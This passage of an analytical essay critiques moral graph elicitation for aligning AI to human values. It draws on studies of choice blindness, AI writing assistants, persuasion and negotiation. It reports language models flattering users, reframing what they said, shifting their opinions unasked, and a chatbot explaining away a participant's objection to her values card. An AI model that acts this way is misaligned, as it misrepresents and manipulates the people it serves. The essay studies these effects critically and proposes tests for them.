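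These claims are quite different. A candidate who loses an election can accept that the count was fair and still believe the voters chose the wrong person. The appendix refers back to the results section, so all three descriptions probably come from one question, most likely the one about a fair position. If so, the trial did not show that nine in ten people put another value above their own. Klingefjord and colleagues also cite this part of the results when they say that a person's support can pass along at least one arrow in the graph, but answers to a question about fairness are weak evidence for that.

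### The ideology test

Klingefjord and colleagues tested whether people with strong political views felt that the interview had misrepresented them. They had a language model rate how ideological each participant's first answer was, from 1 to 5, then compared the ratings with the survey responses. They found no correlation between how ideological a first answer was and whether the participant said that their values expressed what they cared about.

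The prompt for these ratings listed three signs of an ideological answer: repeating political slogans while ignoring the specifics of the question, making strong normative judgments about other people's lives, and trying to persuade the reader. These signs are much broader than the researchers' definition, which covers only defences of a social order or political arrangement. Someone who answers the homework question with "Never hit a child" is judging how other people live and hopes to persuade them, but is hardly defending a social order.

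The abortion question asks for advice about another person's life, so any firm answer is likely to include a judgment about it. A supporter of abortion rights can avoid such judgments more easily, by writing that the girl should decide for herself, but an opponent who believes she would be killing someone can't give that reason without judging what she is about to do. The model would therefore tend to rate the opponent as more ideological, even if both had thought about the question equally carefully.

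Klingefjord and colleagues present the woman's change from "murder" to "Religious Adherence" and then to "Faith-anchored personal growth" as evidence that their method resists slogans and social pressure. By their measure, a card improves when it drops a judgment about other people. If the participant most wanted to express that judgment, dropping it makes the card less faithful to their view, but the measure would still record an improvement. This woman supported her answer with scripture, a belief about fetal pain and an episode from her own life, so she was not just repeating a slogan.

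### What approval proves

People sometimes approve statements that contradict what they said a few minutes earlier. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) showed this with a magic trick in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. Some rated general principles, and others rated statements about current controversies in Sweden, such as whether the government should monitor email to combat terrorism.

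The questionnaire was on a clipboard, with some of the statements on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants turned the page, the slip stuck to the back of the board and exposed statements with the opposite meaning. The ratings stayed the same, so someone who had strongly opposed surveillance now appeared to strongly support it. The researchers then asked participants to read out some of their answers and explain them.

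Participants failed to notice just over half of the reversals, and 69% of participants accepted at least one. Three raters who did not know the original answers judged the explanations and found that 53% of participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their earlier view at least once. People who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing reversals than others. Those who felt strongly about a particular statement noticed more often, but even when they had chosen 1 or 9, they missed almost a third of the reversals.

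The choice blindness that Hall and colleagues found suggests that participants can approve a card, and even fluently explain why it is right, when it is seriously wrong. But errors should be easier to catch in a values interview. Hall's participants had only rated statements someone else wrote, whereas people in the moral graph trial had just spent several minutes describing their views in their own words, and the chatbot invited them to correct the card. The woman in the published interview did notice that her card was wrong, but the chatbot explained her objection away instead of correcting the wording, which a participant's careful reading cannot prevent.

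Writing assistants offer a closer parallel. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 people in Britain to write paragraphs about political questions. A language model also wrote a paragraph for each person, based on a rating, bullet points or the person's own text. The writers could edit it until it reflected their opinion, but they made changes only 23% of the time. They preferred the model's paragraph to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better.

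About 10,000 other people then read the paragraphs without knowing that a model had written any of them. When they read the model's versions, they judged the writers to be 4.5 points out of 100 more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. They also saw less anger and more hope. Most writers had said they did not want a model to make them seem more extreme. Warning a new group of writers about this danger did not lead them to edit more or to prefer their own text.

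Röttger and colleagues then tried to make the model more faithful. Telling it to preserve the writer's stance did not significantly help. They also had it write several versions and used other software to pick the one predicted to distort the stance least, which cut the exaggeration by about half. But writers then preferred the model's paragraph in only 49% of cases, down from 59%, probably because the chosen versions also sounded less clear and confident. Choosing between the two systems by writers' approval would therefore have favored the less accurate one.

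The values cards probably distort in the opposite direction, since they make people sound milder. But in both cases a model puts someone's views into words and the person accepts the result. Edelman and colleagues warn that, with free text, a user's satisfaction may reflect subtle manipulation. The same warning applies to participants in moral graph elicitation.

A person's approval still matters. The woman's outright rejection of her card would have been strong evidence against it, and a method that ignored her would be worse. Approval makes it likely that a card contains something the person cares about. It is much weaker evidence that the card has the right scope, and weaker still that nothing important is missing, because participants judge the text they see and nobody asks them what it leaves out.

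### Interviews that change minds

A restatement can also match what someone thinks at the end of an interview because the interview has changed her mind. Campaigners try to change voters' minds with a rather similar conversation, called deep canvassing. A canvasser asks a voter what she thinks about an issue, listens without judging, and invites her to tell a personal story, often about a time when someone treated her badly for being different. The canvasser usually tells a story too.

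David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested the technique in Miami. *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016) reports that conversations of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. In 2020, Kalla and Broockman published three more field experiments on attitudes to immigrants and transgender people. Exchanging stories without judgment had small effects that lasted at least four months, while conversations that relied on arguments alone had no detectable effect.

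The chatbot in the moral graph trial also avoids judgment and asks for personal stories, so its questions may change the values they are meant to record. The comparison is imperfect, because canvassers decide in advance which view to promote, whereas the chatbot's designers wanted to learn what people valued. Later work by Kalla and Broockman suggests that hearing about another person's experience matters more than telling one's own story. If so, the interview may be less of a concern than the trial's next stage, where participants read a model's stories about people who had become wiser.

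Language models can change people's views without being instructed to. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 616 people in Britain on whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Some participants talked aloud for about ten minutes with GPT-4o instructed to defend one side, and others with GPT-4o given no stance. A control group recorded their own views without talking to a model.

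Compared with the control group, people who talked to the model when it had no stance to defend moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough" on an 11-point scale. People moved 0.96 points in that direction when the model defended that side, and 0.38 points the other way when it defended the opposite side. Frantzi and colleagues think the model has a leaning that shows even when nobody asks it to take a side. Ten minutes of conversation with a neutral human interviewer might also have changed some minds, but the study didn't include any for comparison.

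A second model classified what GPT-4o did in each conversation. In 98% of conversations, GPT-4o changed the meaning, framing or supposed cause of something the person had said. It also nearly always flattered people or avoided really challenging them. People felt that the model agreed with them more when it did this, but flattery was not associated with how far their opinions moved. They also found the model about equally persuasive whichever side it took, although its effects on their opinions differed. Participants' impressions were therefore a poor guide to how much the conversation had influenced them.

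The temporary shift towards personal values in *Deflecting the Value Compass* came from conversations that were closer to a values interview. Two hundred Americans each advised people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner wanted to stay. Before giving advice on the second dilemma, most talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers told the models to act as a "thinking partner" without promoting any values or recommending a decision. The other participants read a fixed, AI-written text about the same considerations.

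People who talked to a model moved by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, compared with those who only read the text. Values such as achievement and power rose the most. How highly people rated the model did not predict how far they moved. The advice they wrote also kept words and ideas from their conversation with the model.

Although the shift soon faded, a card from such a conversation would stay in the graph. "Informed Autonomy" and "Faith-anchored personal growth" may also reflect a chatbot's influence, since both emphasise the individual, like the values that rose in this experiment. But the trial used an older model, and Americans may favour such values anyway.

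### Testing fidelity

Edelman and colleagues list as an open question how to tell whether an AI system is giving people genuine moral assistance or subtly manipulating them. Researchers could begin to answer it for values cards by interviewing the same people with two different scripts. One could ask what they notice when they make choices, as in the trial. People with another theory of values could write the second, which would accept a belief about the soul or a duty to obey God as an answer. Half the participants would begin with each script, and the two interviews would be a few months apart.

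Judges who didn't know whose cards they were reading could then use the designers' rules for merging cards to decide which ones expressed the same value. If Martin's two cards matched each other much more often than they matched other people's cards from the same script, they would contain something of his own. If cards matched mainly when they came from the same script, most of their content would have come from whoever wrote the script.

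Researchers could also test whether people recognise their own cards. A month after the interview, Martin could see five cards about phones, one from his interview and four from parents with similar views, all written in the same style. The other four have to be close to his because he could easily tell a card about trust from one about exam results. If 100 parents guessed, about 20 would choose their own card, and 30 or more would do so in only about one in a hundred such experiments. A high score would still not prove that the cards were complete, because parents might recognise theirs from a single phrase.

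To find out what a card omits, researchers could use blind readers, as Röttger and colleagues did. Some readers would see a participant's first answer, others the card, and others the winning card in that branch. All of them would predict how the participant would answer further questions, including whether abortion is wrong and whether ChatGPT should encourage a Muslim to follow Islam. Comparing these predictions with the participant's own answers would show how much information was lost at each step. Someone who saw only "Faith-anchored personal growth" might not guess that the woman in the published interview considered abortion murder.

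A version of Hall's trick would show how reliable participants' approval is. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 50 people compared pairs of texts and, on some trials, had to justify a choice they had not made. Researchers could make a similar change to a card, such as replacing "my daughter" with "children", and tell participants about the change afterwards. If 95% approved their real cards and 90% approved the altered ones, approval would be very weak evidence that a card's scope was right. It would be good evidence if only 20% approved the altered cards.

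Designers could, without waiting for these results, ask each participant what the card leaves out and attach the answer word for word. They would also have to tell participants truthfully who the card might affect. The woman in the published interview had already written her addition, "only with fellow Christians". If it were attached, anyone who used her card would have to decide what to do about it.

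## Are values more widely shared than positions, and does sharing them decide anything?

Even if every values card were accurate, opponents might still hold different values, or hold the same ones and disagree about what to do. The Meaning Alignment Institute says in its 2023 report on the moral graph trial that disagreement about values is at least partly an illusion, because people confuse values with ideological commitments. Whether that is right depends on what counts as sharing a value.

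### Four degrees of agreement

In the weakest kind of agreement, people accept each other's values as legitimate. Anna might not care much about giving children responsibility but still accept that a reasonable parent could, and that the school should consider Martin's concern. Dryzek and Niemeyer call this normative meta-consensus. They distinguish it from two other kinds of meta-consensus, one in which people accept that their opponents' disputed beliefs are credible and one in which they agree on what the options are.

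Anna and Martin agree more closely if they both hold the value, so that each tries to honour it in their own choices. They agree more closely still if they rank it the same way against other values in the same situation. Finally, they may apply it alike, reaching the same judgment about what it requires in a particular case.

People can give their values the same weights and still disagree about a policy because they expect different effects. Suppose Anna and Martin both give attention a weight of 6 and trust a weight of 4. Anna expects an all-day phone ban to improve attention by 5 units and damage trust by 4, so she scores it 6 × 5 − 4 × 4 = 14 and supports it. Martin expects the same damage to trust, but thinks bored pupils will find other distractions and that attention will improve by only 2 units. He scores the ban 6 × 2 − 4 × 4 = −4 and opposes it, even though he and Anna would give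 the same answers in an interview about their values.

A shared value can still rule out some options. If both parents care about trusting children, neither is likely to propose that teachers read pupils' messages. But a school board choosing between a locker and a schoolbag usually needs people to rank and apply their values in the same way. Most evidence that people share values concerns the two weaker degrees of sharing.

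### Counting support across groups

Anyone who claims that opposed groups agree has to decide how to measure agreement. Cross-group endorsement means that each of several opposed groups approves of a statement, which is different from the statement getting many votes in total. Suppose 70% of a population belongs to group L and 30% to group R, and everyone votes on two statements.

| | Approval in L | Approval in R | Total approval | Group rates multiplied |
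|---|---|---|---|---|
| First statement | 90% | 20% | 69% | 0.18 |
| Second statement | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.42 |

The first statement has higher total approval, at 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 20% = 69%, although four in five members of R reject it. The second scores higher if we multiply the groups' approval rates, because a low rate in either group reduces the product. Collective Constitutional AI used a measure of this kind to choose its principles.

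Multiplying the groups' approval rates gives a group of 3% as much influence as a group of 97%, which protects minorities but also lets a small group block almost anything. The result also depends on how the researcher divides people into groups. If we sorted the same voters by age, and 69% of both the young and the old approved of the first statement, its product would be 0.48 and it would beat the second.

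Vague statements also score well on such measures, because no group has a reason to reject them. An example is the principle from Anthropic's exercise that a chatbot should always do the right thing.

The moral graph used no cross-group formula because the Meaning Alignment Institute considered one unnecessary. It kept the arrows whose direction few participants disputed, which can hide division within a group. If L is 70% of the population and R is 30%, and 95% of L and 60% of R accept an arrow while everyone else thinks it should point the other way, only 15.5% of the population objects, but 40% of R does. The risk is smaller for Republicans and Democrats, who are closer in size than L and R.

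### Did the trial find convergence?

The Meaning Alignment Institute reports that Republicans and Democrats gave slightly different values in their interviews but often agreed when they compared values. To confirm this, its researchers searched the data for cases in which a Republican voted for one value, a Democrat voted for another, and both judged a third value wiser than their own. They report many such cases.

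This finding is more interesting than a popular slogan would be, because it concerns how people rank values. However, one Republican and one Democrat who agree are enough to make a case, and a sample of 500 Americans would contain some such pairs even if most members of the two parties disagreed. The percentage of each party that accepted each arrow would be much better evidence.

Few people judged each arrow. If each of the 500 participants read three stories, they gave about 1,500 judgments, which is at most 15 per arrow on average for a graph with 100 arrows. Suppose a quarter of Americans would say that an arrow points the wrong way. In a random group of 15 voters, there is a 24% chance that at most two would say so, and the arrow could then look almost uncontested.

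The main evidence for convergence is that the researchers had to drop only 2 of 71 candidate arrows because voters disagreed about the direction. This is more informative than the agreement in the finished graph, since they left unresolved conflicts out. But the result is less striking than it would be if voters had judged pairs of values on their own, because they had just read the model's stories in favour of each change.

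Neither the paper by Klingefjord and colleagues nor the 2023 report describes a test with reversed stories, in which half the participants would read about a parent moving from curiosity to discipline. If 85% of those who read the original story and 15% of those who read the reversed one thought the parent had become wiser, the story's direction would have had little effect on which approach people considered wiser. If the figures were 85% and 80%, people would mostly have been agreeing with whichever story they read.

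Klingefjord and colleagues suggest replacing the model's stories with participants' own accounts of how their values changed. These accounts would be better evidence that people do learn this way. But they would also favour one direction of change, because people who tell such stories usually believe their present view is better.

Participants did not accept every change they were offered. They found neither curiosity nor a healthy family environment wiser than the other, so the stories evidently left them some room to judge for themselves.

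It also matters what people agree about. On the abortion question, participants thought it wiser for a chatbot to help a confused person engage with her confusion than to help her follow her intuition. They also preferred helping people find mentors or explore their options to giving them a bulleted list of viewpoints, and thought helping them think critically about those viewpoints was better still. These are sensible views about how to give advice, and people can hold them whatever they think about abortion. The Meaning Alignment Institute reports that Republicans and Democrats agreed on the chatbot's values "despite having different views about abortion itself".

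### General values and vague values

Participants in the trial approved cards from other scenarios as often as cards from their own, about 38% of the time. This may be because the cards are general enough to give definite guidance in many situations, or because they are too vague to give much guidance in any, which leaves people little reason to object to them.

We can't tell which from the approval rate alone. Klingefjord and colleagues drew the cards from the 12 with the highest approval rates and the 12 newest, so many of them had already proved popular. But participants chose, on average, only slightly more than two of the six cards they saw. If the cards had lacked any content, people might have approved nearly all of them.

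Klingefjord and colleagues also give a demonstration in which one of them played a parent whose child did not want to take prescribed Ritalin, and GPT-4 replied using cards from the trial. None of the trial's three questions was about medication, so GPT-4 was using the cards in a new situation. The demonstration doesn't show whether another reader would have drawn the same advice from those cards.

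To test directly whether a card is general or vague, researchers could show several people the card and two possible answers to a question, then ask which answer follows the card better. The card would be general if nearly everyone picked the same answer to each question about homework, abortion and rioters' weapons. An even split would mean it was vague, however many people had approved it.

### When to stop asking "why?"

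Someone who keeps asking people for their reasons will nearly always reach something they share with their opponents. For example, a mediator might keep asking Anna why she wants a ban and show each answer to Martin.

| Anna's answer | Who accepts it | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| The school should ban phones | Anna | Any rule that lets pupils carry phones |
| Nothing should interrupt lessons | Both parents | Phones that ring or light up in class |
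| Children should learn to control their own attention | Both parents | Very little, since both think their own rule would teach this |
| Children should grow up to live well | Almost everyone | Nothing that the school is considering |

Each "why?" moves from a means to the end it serves. People can usually pursue an end in several ways, so someone who rejects the means may still accept the end. By the fourth answer, Anna agrees with Martin and almost every other parent in the country, but the answer no longer helps the school choose a rule. The second answer is the useful one because it is specific enough to suggest locking the phones away.

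The Meaning Alignment Institute writes that people agree much more when asked the "slightly more abstract question" of what a chatbot should take into account. This is probably true, but people in most disputes would agree more on a more abstract question, so the added agreement is weak evidence that the two sides were closer than they seemed.

Someone also has to decide when to stop asking questions. Anna can tell the mediator that the questions have become silly, whereas in moral graph elicitation they continue until the model can confidently write a value in the required format. Klingefjord and colleagues say they can also tune how specific the cards are, which they see as an advantage because it helps the values carry over to new situations. But more general cards would be easier to merge and more people would approve them, so a finding that people share values partly reflects how specific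 the designers chose to make the cards.

A good interviewer also asks questions that make an answer more specific. Edelman and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that might find out whether a user who wants "healthy living" means vitality and joy in physical activity or better results on medical tests. A card that lists what someone notices is likewise more specific than the word "health". But the added detail tends to reveal differences, as it did with the three cards for honesty. Values may look more widely shared than positions when an interviewer moves from "ban phones" to "attention", but less so when the interviewer asks what attention involves.

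A mediator could reasonably stop at the last answer that still rules out something a party has proposed. To check this, Anna and Martin can each try to name a rule they would give up for the sake of children's self-control. If neither can, they share a value that does not yet help them decide.

### Agreement on principles and disagreement about cases

In *Fundamental Principles of Democracy* (1960), the political scientists James Prothro and Charles Grigg compared support for general principles with support for their application. They asked registered voters in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida, about principles such as majority rule and a minority's freedom to criticise majority decisions. About 95% or more agreed with each one.

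Prothro and Grigg then asked about ten specific cases. In each case, fewer than nine in ten people gave the answer that the researchers thought followed from the principles. Fewer than half would have let a communist speak in favour of communism in their city, and about half would have restricted voting to people well informed about the issue.

Some of these voters were probably inconsistent, or had never thought about what free speech requires. Others may have been applying a different principle. Someone who would let only taxpayers vote on a local tax could believe in political equality and also believe that those who pay should decide. The disagreement is then about which principle has priority, and pointing out that everyone supports equality will not resolve it.

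The survey took place in two cities during the Cold War, so its percentages are weak evidence of what Americans think now. Its pattern is still a reason for caution when counting approvals of values cards. If 95% of parents agreed that schools should respect children's growing independence, the school board would not know how many of them would accept a locked cupboard.

People's answers about specific cases do not always predict what they will tolerate. Many of the Tallahassee voters said that a Black person should not be allowed to run for mayor, but Prothro and Grigg noted that a Black candidate had campaigned for that office a few months earlier and nobody had tried to stop him. People may accept in practice what they reject in a survey, perhaps because they respect the procedure or don't care enough to act.

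More recent research suggests that people can at least recognise each other's applications of a value. In *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (2018), Paul Hanel and colleagues asked students in Brazil, India and Britain for typical examples of behaviour that expressed various values. The examples differed between countries and varied a great deal within each one, yet students could match examples to the right values even when only people in another country had suggested them. Similarly, Anna might never think of a phone as a way to show trust, but she might understand at once when Martin explains it and still think the rule was wrong.

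### Do people rank values alike?

Average rankings of values are surprisingly similar around the world. Shalom Schwartz and Anat Bardi's *Value Hierarchies Across Cultures* (2001) compared fairly representative samples from 13 countries, schoolteachers from 56 countries and students from 54. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) usually ranked highest, while power, tradition and stimulation usually ranked lowest.

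This is good evidence against the idea that each culture has entirely different priorities. It is weaker evidence that any two people rank values alike, because averages can hide disagreement. Suppose half the people in one town put tradition first and self-direction last, and the other half do the reverse. If a second town is split the same way, the two towns will have identical averages, even though people within each town disagree sharply.

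Real populations are less divided than that, but the differences between individuals are large. In *Whence Differences in Value Priorities?* (2011), Ronald Fischer and Schwartz found that people's priorities varied much more within countries than between them. Political opponents usually live in the same country, so similar national averages do little to help a mediator.

The values in these surveys are also very broad. Benevolence, for example, covers the welfare of people someone is often in contact with. Anna and Martin could both rank it first, since each wants what is best for the children around them, without changing their minds about phones.

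### What happens when people disagree about values

Americans often disagree with substantive statements of value. In *Varieties of Values*, Jung and Clifford (2025) surveyed 863 people about 21 values taken from Schwartz's scheme and two other systems. Each person rated up to six of 102 statements, and respondents endorsed the statement in 62% of cases (3,189 of 5,145).

That figure probably understates how many people hold the values, because some of the statements also apply the values to particular issues. For example, the questionnaire that Jung and Clifford used to measure fairness includes the statement that it is morally wrong for rich children to inherit a lot of money while poor children inherit nothing. Someone who cares a great deal about fairness could reject this because she thinks parents may fairly leave their money to whomever they like. The survey would then record a disagreement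 about inheritance as a disagreement about fairness.

Jung and Clifford also asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how closely each answer was connected to their fundamental beliefs about right and wrong. Among people who endorsed the values, care scored 4.25 and fairness 4.18, while power scored 2.92. Liberals' and conservatives' scores had a correlation of 0.77, so the two groups seem to largely agree about which values are moral ones.

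The participants then read descriptions of six imaginary people. Each description gave details such as age, job, religion, political party and favourite hobby, and said whether the person agreed with a statement the participant had rated earlier. The researchers chose these details at random to separate the effect of disagreeing about a value from the effect of belonging to the other party. Participants said how they felt about each person, whether they would like the person as a neighbour, and how comfortable they would be having the person look after their house.

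On a combined scale from 0 to 1, participants rated a person 0.11 lower when they disagreed about a value, and 0.09 lower when the person belonged to the opposing party instead of their own. Disagreement lowered the rating more when participants saw the value as moral. For looking after the house, the drop rose from 0.03 at the lowest level of moral conviction to 0.13 at the highest. Jung and Clifford explain that people see moral claims as true for everyone, and may expect someone who rejects them to be a less trustworthy partner.

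Sharing values appears to affect how people see each other, even when it doesn't settle a policy question. But Jung and Clifford told participants that the other person rejected the statement, which opponents rarely do in ordinary disputes. Martin would say that Anna gives attention too much weight at lunchtime, or that her rule will not produce it, but he would never say that he was against attention. The experiment did not test how people respond to someone who holds the same value but ranks or applies it differently.

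### Models trained on a moral graph

A chatbot would test the claim of convergence in practice, because it has to turn the agreed values into answers. If people who disagree about abortion both approved of those answers, they would have agreed on how to apply a value as well as on the card describing it.

The trial did not include the further steps that the Meaning Alignment Institute planned in 2023. The institute intended to build a larger graph from 100 questions with participants around the world, train a version of ChatGPT on it, and find out whether people considered the result wise. It also planned to check that participants felt the answers expressed their values as they had meant them. In 2024, Klingefjord and colleagues wrote that they were training a model on a new, larger graph and would soon know whether users preferred it.

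Klingefjord described a related but less ambitious project in *Wise AI*, a grant proposal on the funding site Manifund. The plan was to train a model on synthetic data, have crowd workers evaluate it and publish a paper within four to six months. The project's final report contains only a note that other funders had paid for the work and a referral to the institute's newsletter.

The Meaning Alignment Institute did release a model in 2024. According to the accompanying page, *WiseLLama-8B*, the developers trained a small model from Meta's Llama family on synthetic conversations. For each question, a language model identified what was important to consider in the user's situation, then wrote an answer based on those considerations. The trained model marks which consideration inspired each part of its answer, so users can see what it is supposed to be taking into account.

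These considerations have the same form as the items on a values card, but they came from a language model, not from the 500 Americans' interviews or their judgments about which values were wiser. The institute also asked 78 crowd workers to evaluate the model's answers and described the encouraging results as far from conclusive. Even a perfect score would have supported this way of writing answers without showing that people accept a moral graph's guidance.

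Later publications have not settled the question. In December 2025, Edelman and colleagues listed as an open question whether values elicited in this way can reliably guide AI agents in ways users would endorse. In February 2026, the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Model Integrity and Character* argued that people can trust a model with a stable character more than one that merely follows rules. It reported no new test of a trained model and described verifying such integrity as a research question that was still open.

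No one appears to have published a study in which users from opposed groups judge a model trained on a moral graph. Researchers could train two copies of the same model, one with the graph and one without, and have supporters and opponents of abortion rights compare the answers without knowing which copy wrote them. The researchers would then report each group's approval separately. The test should include the girl's likely next question, whether having an abortion would be wrong. A chatbot can answer her first message by suggesting that she talk to someone wise, but if she directly asks whether abortion is wrong, people who believe it is may see even a refusal to take a side as evasive.

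## Does raising values help opponents settle?

Anna and Martin need a phone rule for their children's school whether or not they share any values. A mediator could begin by asking what each of them cares about most, or could stick to practical matters such as lessons, lockers and buses. Psychologists have compared these approaches, mostly by giving pairs of volunteers a dispute to settle.

### Values first or interests first

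Druckman, Broome and Korper (1988), in *Value Differences and Conflict Resolution*, had pairs negotiate over issues that involved both values and interests. Before bargaining, some pairs did exercises meant to help them understand each other's values. Others focused on their interests and set aside their differences over values. In a third group, the negotiators' interests followed directly from their values, but they did no such exercises.

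Pairs in the first two groups settled more of their differences than pairs in the third, and their view of the negotiating climate improved more. So both discussing values and keeping interests separate from them worked better than leaving the two mixed together. In the school's case, Martin might reject one locker timetable after another because each seems to imply that his daughter can't be trusted, while Anna doesn't understand why he objects.

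Once they began to negotiate, pairs that had started with values also cooperated more than pairs that had concentrated on interests. The exercises both informed opponents about values and gave them time to get to know each other before they had anything to lose, so the extra cooperation may not be due to learning about values alone.

In a follow-up, Druckman and Broome (1991) examined this possibility with a simulated conflict between two communities resembling the Greeks and Turks of Cyprus. They varied how familiar negotiators were with their opponents and how much they liked them. In the first experiment, which stopped before the bargaining, people who liked their opponent expected to move further from their initial position. Familiarity mainly made participants think the situation favoured an agreement. In the second experiment, participants negotiated, and reducing either liking or familiarity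 made them less willing to compromise.

Druckman and Broome concluded that the earlier exercises may have worked by producing familiarity and liking together. If so, Anna and Martin might have done as well by spending an hour organising the school fair. To test whether discussing values has an effect of its own, researchers would need a group that talked for just as long about something else.

### The same dispute, framed two ways

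Other researchers have run experiments that keep a dispute the same and change only what people think it is about. Rosabelle Illes describes several in a Leiden University thesis, *Between a rock and a hard place* (2021). In one set, Kouzakova and colleagues (2012) presented the same disagreement as a clash over either values or resources. People who thought values were at stake felt more personally involved and saw less common ground with their opponent. People told to shift the discussion from values to interests felt less involved and saw more common ground.

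This complicates the idea of finding common ground by asking about values. Illes suggests one reason is that people tend to assume others share their values, because they think their own are simply right, and are unpleasantly surprised when an opponent disagrees. But Kouzakova's participants reported how much common ground they saw, which may differ from how much there was. Two people could share most of their values and still fail to notice it after being told that they were in a conflict of values.

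A later experiment shows how this can happen even when the values are compatible. In *Activating an Integrative Mindset Improves the Subjective Outcomes of Value-Driven Conflicts*, Schuster, Harinck and Trötschel (2022) asked 253 people online to play the manager of a travel company. Each had to agree with another company on four of twelve possible sites for future hotels. Half the participants read that their company wanted central sites because it valued sustainable travel, while the other company wanted remote ones to protect local customs and historic places. The other half read that each company was following its customers' tastes, nightlife for one and seclusion for the other.

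Half of each group also read advice before negotiating to treat the other side as a partner, be curious about what the partner needed, and look for unusual solutions. The opponent was a computer program that accepted only one deal, the one that neither side could improve on without making the other worse off. If participants did not propose this deal, the program eventually did.

| Average result | Values, no advice | Values, advice | Customers' tastes, no advice | Customers' tastes, advice |
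|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.79 | 5.22 | 5.47 | 5.32 |
| Belief that both sides could win (1 to 7) | 5.10 | 5.41 | 6.07 | 5.84 |
| Respect for the opponent as an equal (1 to 7) | 5.40 | 5.84 | 5.84 | 5.66 |
| Opponent's gain for each point given up | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.81 |

The satisfaction scores come only from the 191 people who got the best deal, so everyone in that row had the same result. Without advice, those who had negotiated over values were much less satisfied with it, by 0.71 standard deviations (a measure that compares the difference between groups with the usual spread of scores). The advice raised satisfaction among people negotiating over values by 0.47 standard deviations, and the gap between the two kinds of dispute almost disappeared.

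Protecting nature and protecting local customs hardly conflict, and participants could read what the other company wanted. But those who negotiated over values were still less inclined to believe that both sides could win, by 0.86 standard deviations in the groups without advice. Showing Anna and Martin that their values are compatible may therefore not be enough to make them hopeful about an agreement.

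The advice did not help people trade in disputes about values. The last row of the table shows how much the opponent gained, on average, for each point a participant gave up. No group's figure was above 1, which would have meant that concessions increased the total. The advice seemed to help people negotiating over customers' tastes, but that difference could be due to chance. People negotiating over values also proposed more sites that neither company particularly wanted, 2.68 out of a possible eight compared with 1.71, and the advice did not change this.

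Schuster and colleagues suggest that people who feel they are defending a value try to limit their losses on every issue, so they prefer a middling result on all of them to a clear loss on one. For example, Martin might settle for phones in half the lessons and half the lunch breaks, and never propose the trade that would suit both parents better.

### Thinking well of the opponent

If values make disputes harder because people feel that an opponent threatens who they are, reducing that threat should help. Harinck and Druckman (2017), in *Do Negotiation Interventions Matter?*, tested three interventions with 127 pairs who negotiated over either resources or values. Some first thought about the other person's good points, some heard about an identity they shared, some considered the downsides of not settling, and some had no preparation.

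Pairs generally achieved lower joint results in conflicts over values than in conflicts over resources. They pushed their own views harder and traded less when values were at stake, which partly explained the difference. The pattern reversed among pairs who had first thought well of each other. Stressing a shared identity did not bring the same improvement.

The result suggests that telling opponents what they have in common may do less good than getting them to respect each other. A mediator who shows Anna and Martin a values card they have both approved is doing something closer to telling them what they have in common. But a shared identity differs from a shared value, so the comparison is only suggestive. The 127 pairs were also divided among four kinds of preparation and two kinds of conflict, which left about 16 pairs in each of eight groups, and a reversal found in groups that small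 needs to be replicated.

Harinck and Druckman (2019) ran a second experiment in *Values and interests* on how a mediator should follow up. They varied whether negotiators affirmed the other person explicitly or implicitly, and whether the mediator directed the talks or only helped them along. Implicit affirmation with a directive mediator produced the best joint results. Explicit affirmation seemed to work better with a mediator who only helped, though the evidence for this was weaker. A mediator therefore can't rely on explicit affirmation to work regardless of how they then run the talks.

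Thinking about their own values can also make people less defensive. *Intergroup conflict and barriers to common ground* (Sherman, Brookfield and Ortosky, 2017) traces some barriers to settling conflicts to people's defensiveness when they feel threatened. In *Affirming the Self to Promote Agreement With Another* (Ward, Atkins and colleagues, 2011), participants played a student negotiating with a professor over the rewards for a joint project. Some first focused on a personal value important to them, which lowered a psychological barrier to agreement.

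According to Illes, a mediator who uses this technique has people affirm themselves in some area *outside* the dispute, such as a skill they are proud of. Martin might think about his music and then find it easier to listen to Anna. A values interview seems similar, but the interviewer asks him about trusting his daughter, which is what he feels the school has attacked. He may come away calmer or more certain that he must not give in.

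### Sacred values

Some people will not trade a value for anything. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) reports surveys of 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or its smaller ally Islamic Jihad. All of them opposed compromise on the issues they were asked about in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and about 80% of the refugees would refuse it however much their people stood to gain. The researchers called this group "moral absolutists".

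Each participant read one of three versions of an imaginary peace deal. In one survey, refugees read that Palestinians would get a state in the West Bank and Gaza but give up their right to return to their homes in Israel. Some read only this. Others read that the United States and the European Union would also pay Palestine a billion dollars a year for 100 years. The rest read that Israel, for its part, would give up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank.

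When the deal included a material benefit, participants who were not absolutists showed less anger and less support for violence, as an economist would expect, but absolutists showed more of both. Absolutists reacted this way to offers of money and also to offers of a life free from the threat of violence. Atran writes in an article for Library of Social Science (2018) that such offers could also backfire among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians.

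Absolutists became less hostile when the other side gave up something sacred of its own. The odds that a Palestinian student would express intense anger and disgust fell to 0.52 times their level under the plain deal, and the odds that a refugee would feel joy at news of a suicide attack fell by about as much. Among settlers, the odds of intense support for violence fell to a quarter. If half of each group had reacted in these ways to the plain deal, the share would fall to about a third among students and refugees and a fifth among settlers. Participants did not think symbolic concessions made a deal more likely to succeed, so they do not seem to have been responding to better prospects of peace.

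These concessions look easy to make only to the side that receives them. In one of the refugee surveys, the symbolic concession was for Israel to recognise the historic legitimacy of the right of return, without letting refugees settle there. In one of the settler surveys, almost the same statement was the painful part of the deal. A mediator looking for a gesture that is easy for one side and means a great deal to the other may find that it violates a sacred value of the side making it.

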